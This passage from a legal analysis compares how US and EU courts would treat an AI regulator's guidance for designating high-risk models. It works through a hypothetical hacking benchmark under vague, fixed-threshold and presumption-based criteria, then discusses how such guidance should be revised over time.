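Keeping guidance secret helps the government because a company can't accuse an agency of breaking a document the company has never read. But secrecy also brings legal risks. In *Ruiz*, the Bureau of Indian Affairs could not enforce a restriction on benefits that it should have published. The Administrative Procedure Act still prevents an agency from using a rule of that kind against someone who had no actual notice of it, unless the agency had lawful grounds for keeping it secret. This is one reason the dispute over the national-security exemption matters.

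Informal requests and a statutory exemption protect the government from legal challenge more than vague guidance does. If a company delays a release because an official asked it to, there may be no decision to challenge. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from review under the Administrative Procedure Act, so publishing the framework would probably not have exposed the government to much more litigation.

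The Commission could not run designation in this way. It has to adopt a formal decision, give the provider reasons and keep a public list of models with systemic risk. It could withdraw the Guidelines, but Annex XIII and the provider's right to a hearing would remain.

### One criterion drafted three ways

A statute might let a regulator designate AI models that could cause widespread harm, and might list hacking ability among the factors to consider. The regulator might then use a test of 100 tasks, keeping the tasks secret but telling companies their scores.

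One company's model completes 55 tasks on its own and 72 when testers connect it to a free software tool that anyone can download. The regulator designates the model and reports both results in its decision. A rival's model completes 57 on its own and only 58 with the tool, so the regulator doesn't designate it, but the decision doesn't mention the rival. The designated company challenges the decision in court.

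| What the regulator had published | Likely result in the US | Likely result in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| **Vague factor:** it will consider a model's hacking ability and any other relevant factor | No change of position, but the regulator is exposed over the rival | No self-limitation, but the regulator is exposed over the rival |
| **Fixed rule:** it will designate every model that completes 60 tasks, and no others | The regulator probably loses for an unexplained departure, and the rule itself is open to attack | The regulator probably loses unless it can show exceptional circumstances |
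| **Presumption:** 60 tasks is the normal threshold, but it will depart from this if the score misstates what the model can do in ordinary use | The regulator followed its guidance, but is still exposed over the rival | The regulator followed its guidance, but is still exposed over the rival |

#### The vague factor

The company can't show that the regulator departed from its guidance. The result of 72 is also a good reason to worry about the model, so the regulator should win on that point.

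But the company can ask why its rival, which scored higher on the basic test, was not designated. The regulator has a strong answer but left it out of the decision, and its lawyers would struggle to add it later in either system. The vague wording protects the regulator from a claim about its guidance, but the company can still challenge the reasons given for the decision.

#### The fixed rule

The company can now argue simply that 55 is below the regulator's threshold of 60. The regulator described the tool in its decision but never admitted that it was departing from its own threshold. A US court that applied inconsistency review to guidance would probably send the decision back. If the regulator replied that the threshold was never binding, the judge would ask why it had promised to designate "no others".

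A company whose model completed 64 tasks might instead argue that the threshold was in effect a legislative rule, since the regulator had left itself no room to decide otherwise. The regulator could face this challenge while another company was suing it for ignoring the threshold.

In the EU, the fixed rule would limit the regulator's discretion if the statute allowed it to set such a rule in guidance. *Kotnik* would still permit a departure from the rule in exceptional circumstances. The tool's effect might count as exceptional if it were specific to this model. But if the tool improved many models in the same way, the circumstances would be ordinary, and the regulator should have changed the rule before relying on that effect.

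#### The presumption

The regulator can now defend the designation by pointing to its guidance. It said it would look beyond the score if the score did not reflect what a model could do in ordinary use, and it found that a free tool raised the number of tasks this model could do from 55 to 72. The company can still argue that few people use the tool or that the testers gave the model too much help. Both arguments are useful because they concern how dangerous the model is.

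This wording also suits both US and EU law. It leaves a US regulator enough discretion to have a good argument under the binding-norm test, provided the regulator listens to companies and sometimes changes its mind. In the EU, a general rule with reasoned exceptions is close to what the Court of Justice described in *Kotnik*.

The presumption can also work in the provider's favour. Suppose the model that completed 64 tasks did so because the answers had leaked into its training data. Its provider could show that the score was misleading and ask the regulator not to designate it. Under the fixed rule, the regulator would have promised to designate the model anyway.

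The failure to explain the rival's treatment is still a weakness in the decision, because no form of guidance can make up for a missing reason. But an official who has to justify an exception based on a tool is more likely to ask what the tool does for other models. The official would then have the rival's score of 58 and would probably include it.

A presumption can fail if its exceptions are too broad. If the regulator may depart from the threshold for "any other relevant reason", the guidance is as vague as it would be without a threshold. But the regulator needs some way to deal with a danger that nobody foresaw, such as a model that is poor at hacking but very good at manipulating people. It could reserve the right to act on a new danger, provided it describes the danger in its decision and adds it to the next version of the guidance.

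### How should precise guidance change?

A regulator can update precise guidance frequently without causing confusion if it dates each version, keeps the old ones available and states in every decision which one it applied. A short note on what changed and why would also give a US agency most of the explanation it needs under *Fox* before anyone sues. FSOC's successive versions are easier to compare because it published its reasons for changing them.

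The Commission has set no date for reviewing its AI Guidelines, so nobody can easily tell when a review is overdue. A fixed schedule, perhaps yearly, would be clearer, and a regulator could still revise its guidance sooner. The old version should stay in force until the new one is ready, because if guidance expired automatically and the regulator was late, firms would have only the statute.

Agencies may need different arrangements for this. Jill Family's *Easing the Guidance Document Dilemma Agency by Agency* (2013) recommends that the US immigration agency adopt its own published practices for guidance, since applicants tend to follow its policies as if they were law. A regulator of AI models might promise two or three weeks for public comment on ordinary changes. That would slow the regulator down a little, but AI companies and safety researchers would probably spot mistakes its staff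 had missed.

The regulator should also announce a change before applying it. Suppose it announces in January that the threshold will fall from 60 tasks to 45 on 1 March. Some companies may hurry to release models in February, but they will gain little if the new threshold applies to every designation made after 1 March, whenever the model came out. EU companies generally can't expect a policy to stay the same, as the pipe makers found. A US agency would have to consider how far companies had relied on the old threshold, and could give those with models already on sale a few months to carry out the required evaluations.

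Sometimes the regulator can't wait until March. If testers discover in January that a model scoring 50 can shut down hospital computers, the regulator should be able to designate it at once. It would need to acknowledge the departure from its guidance and explain the emergency in its decision. *Affish*, in which public health outweighed an importer's expectations, would support this exception in the EU. The regulator should use it rarely, because companies will stop relying on the published dates if every change is justified as an emergency.
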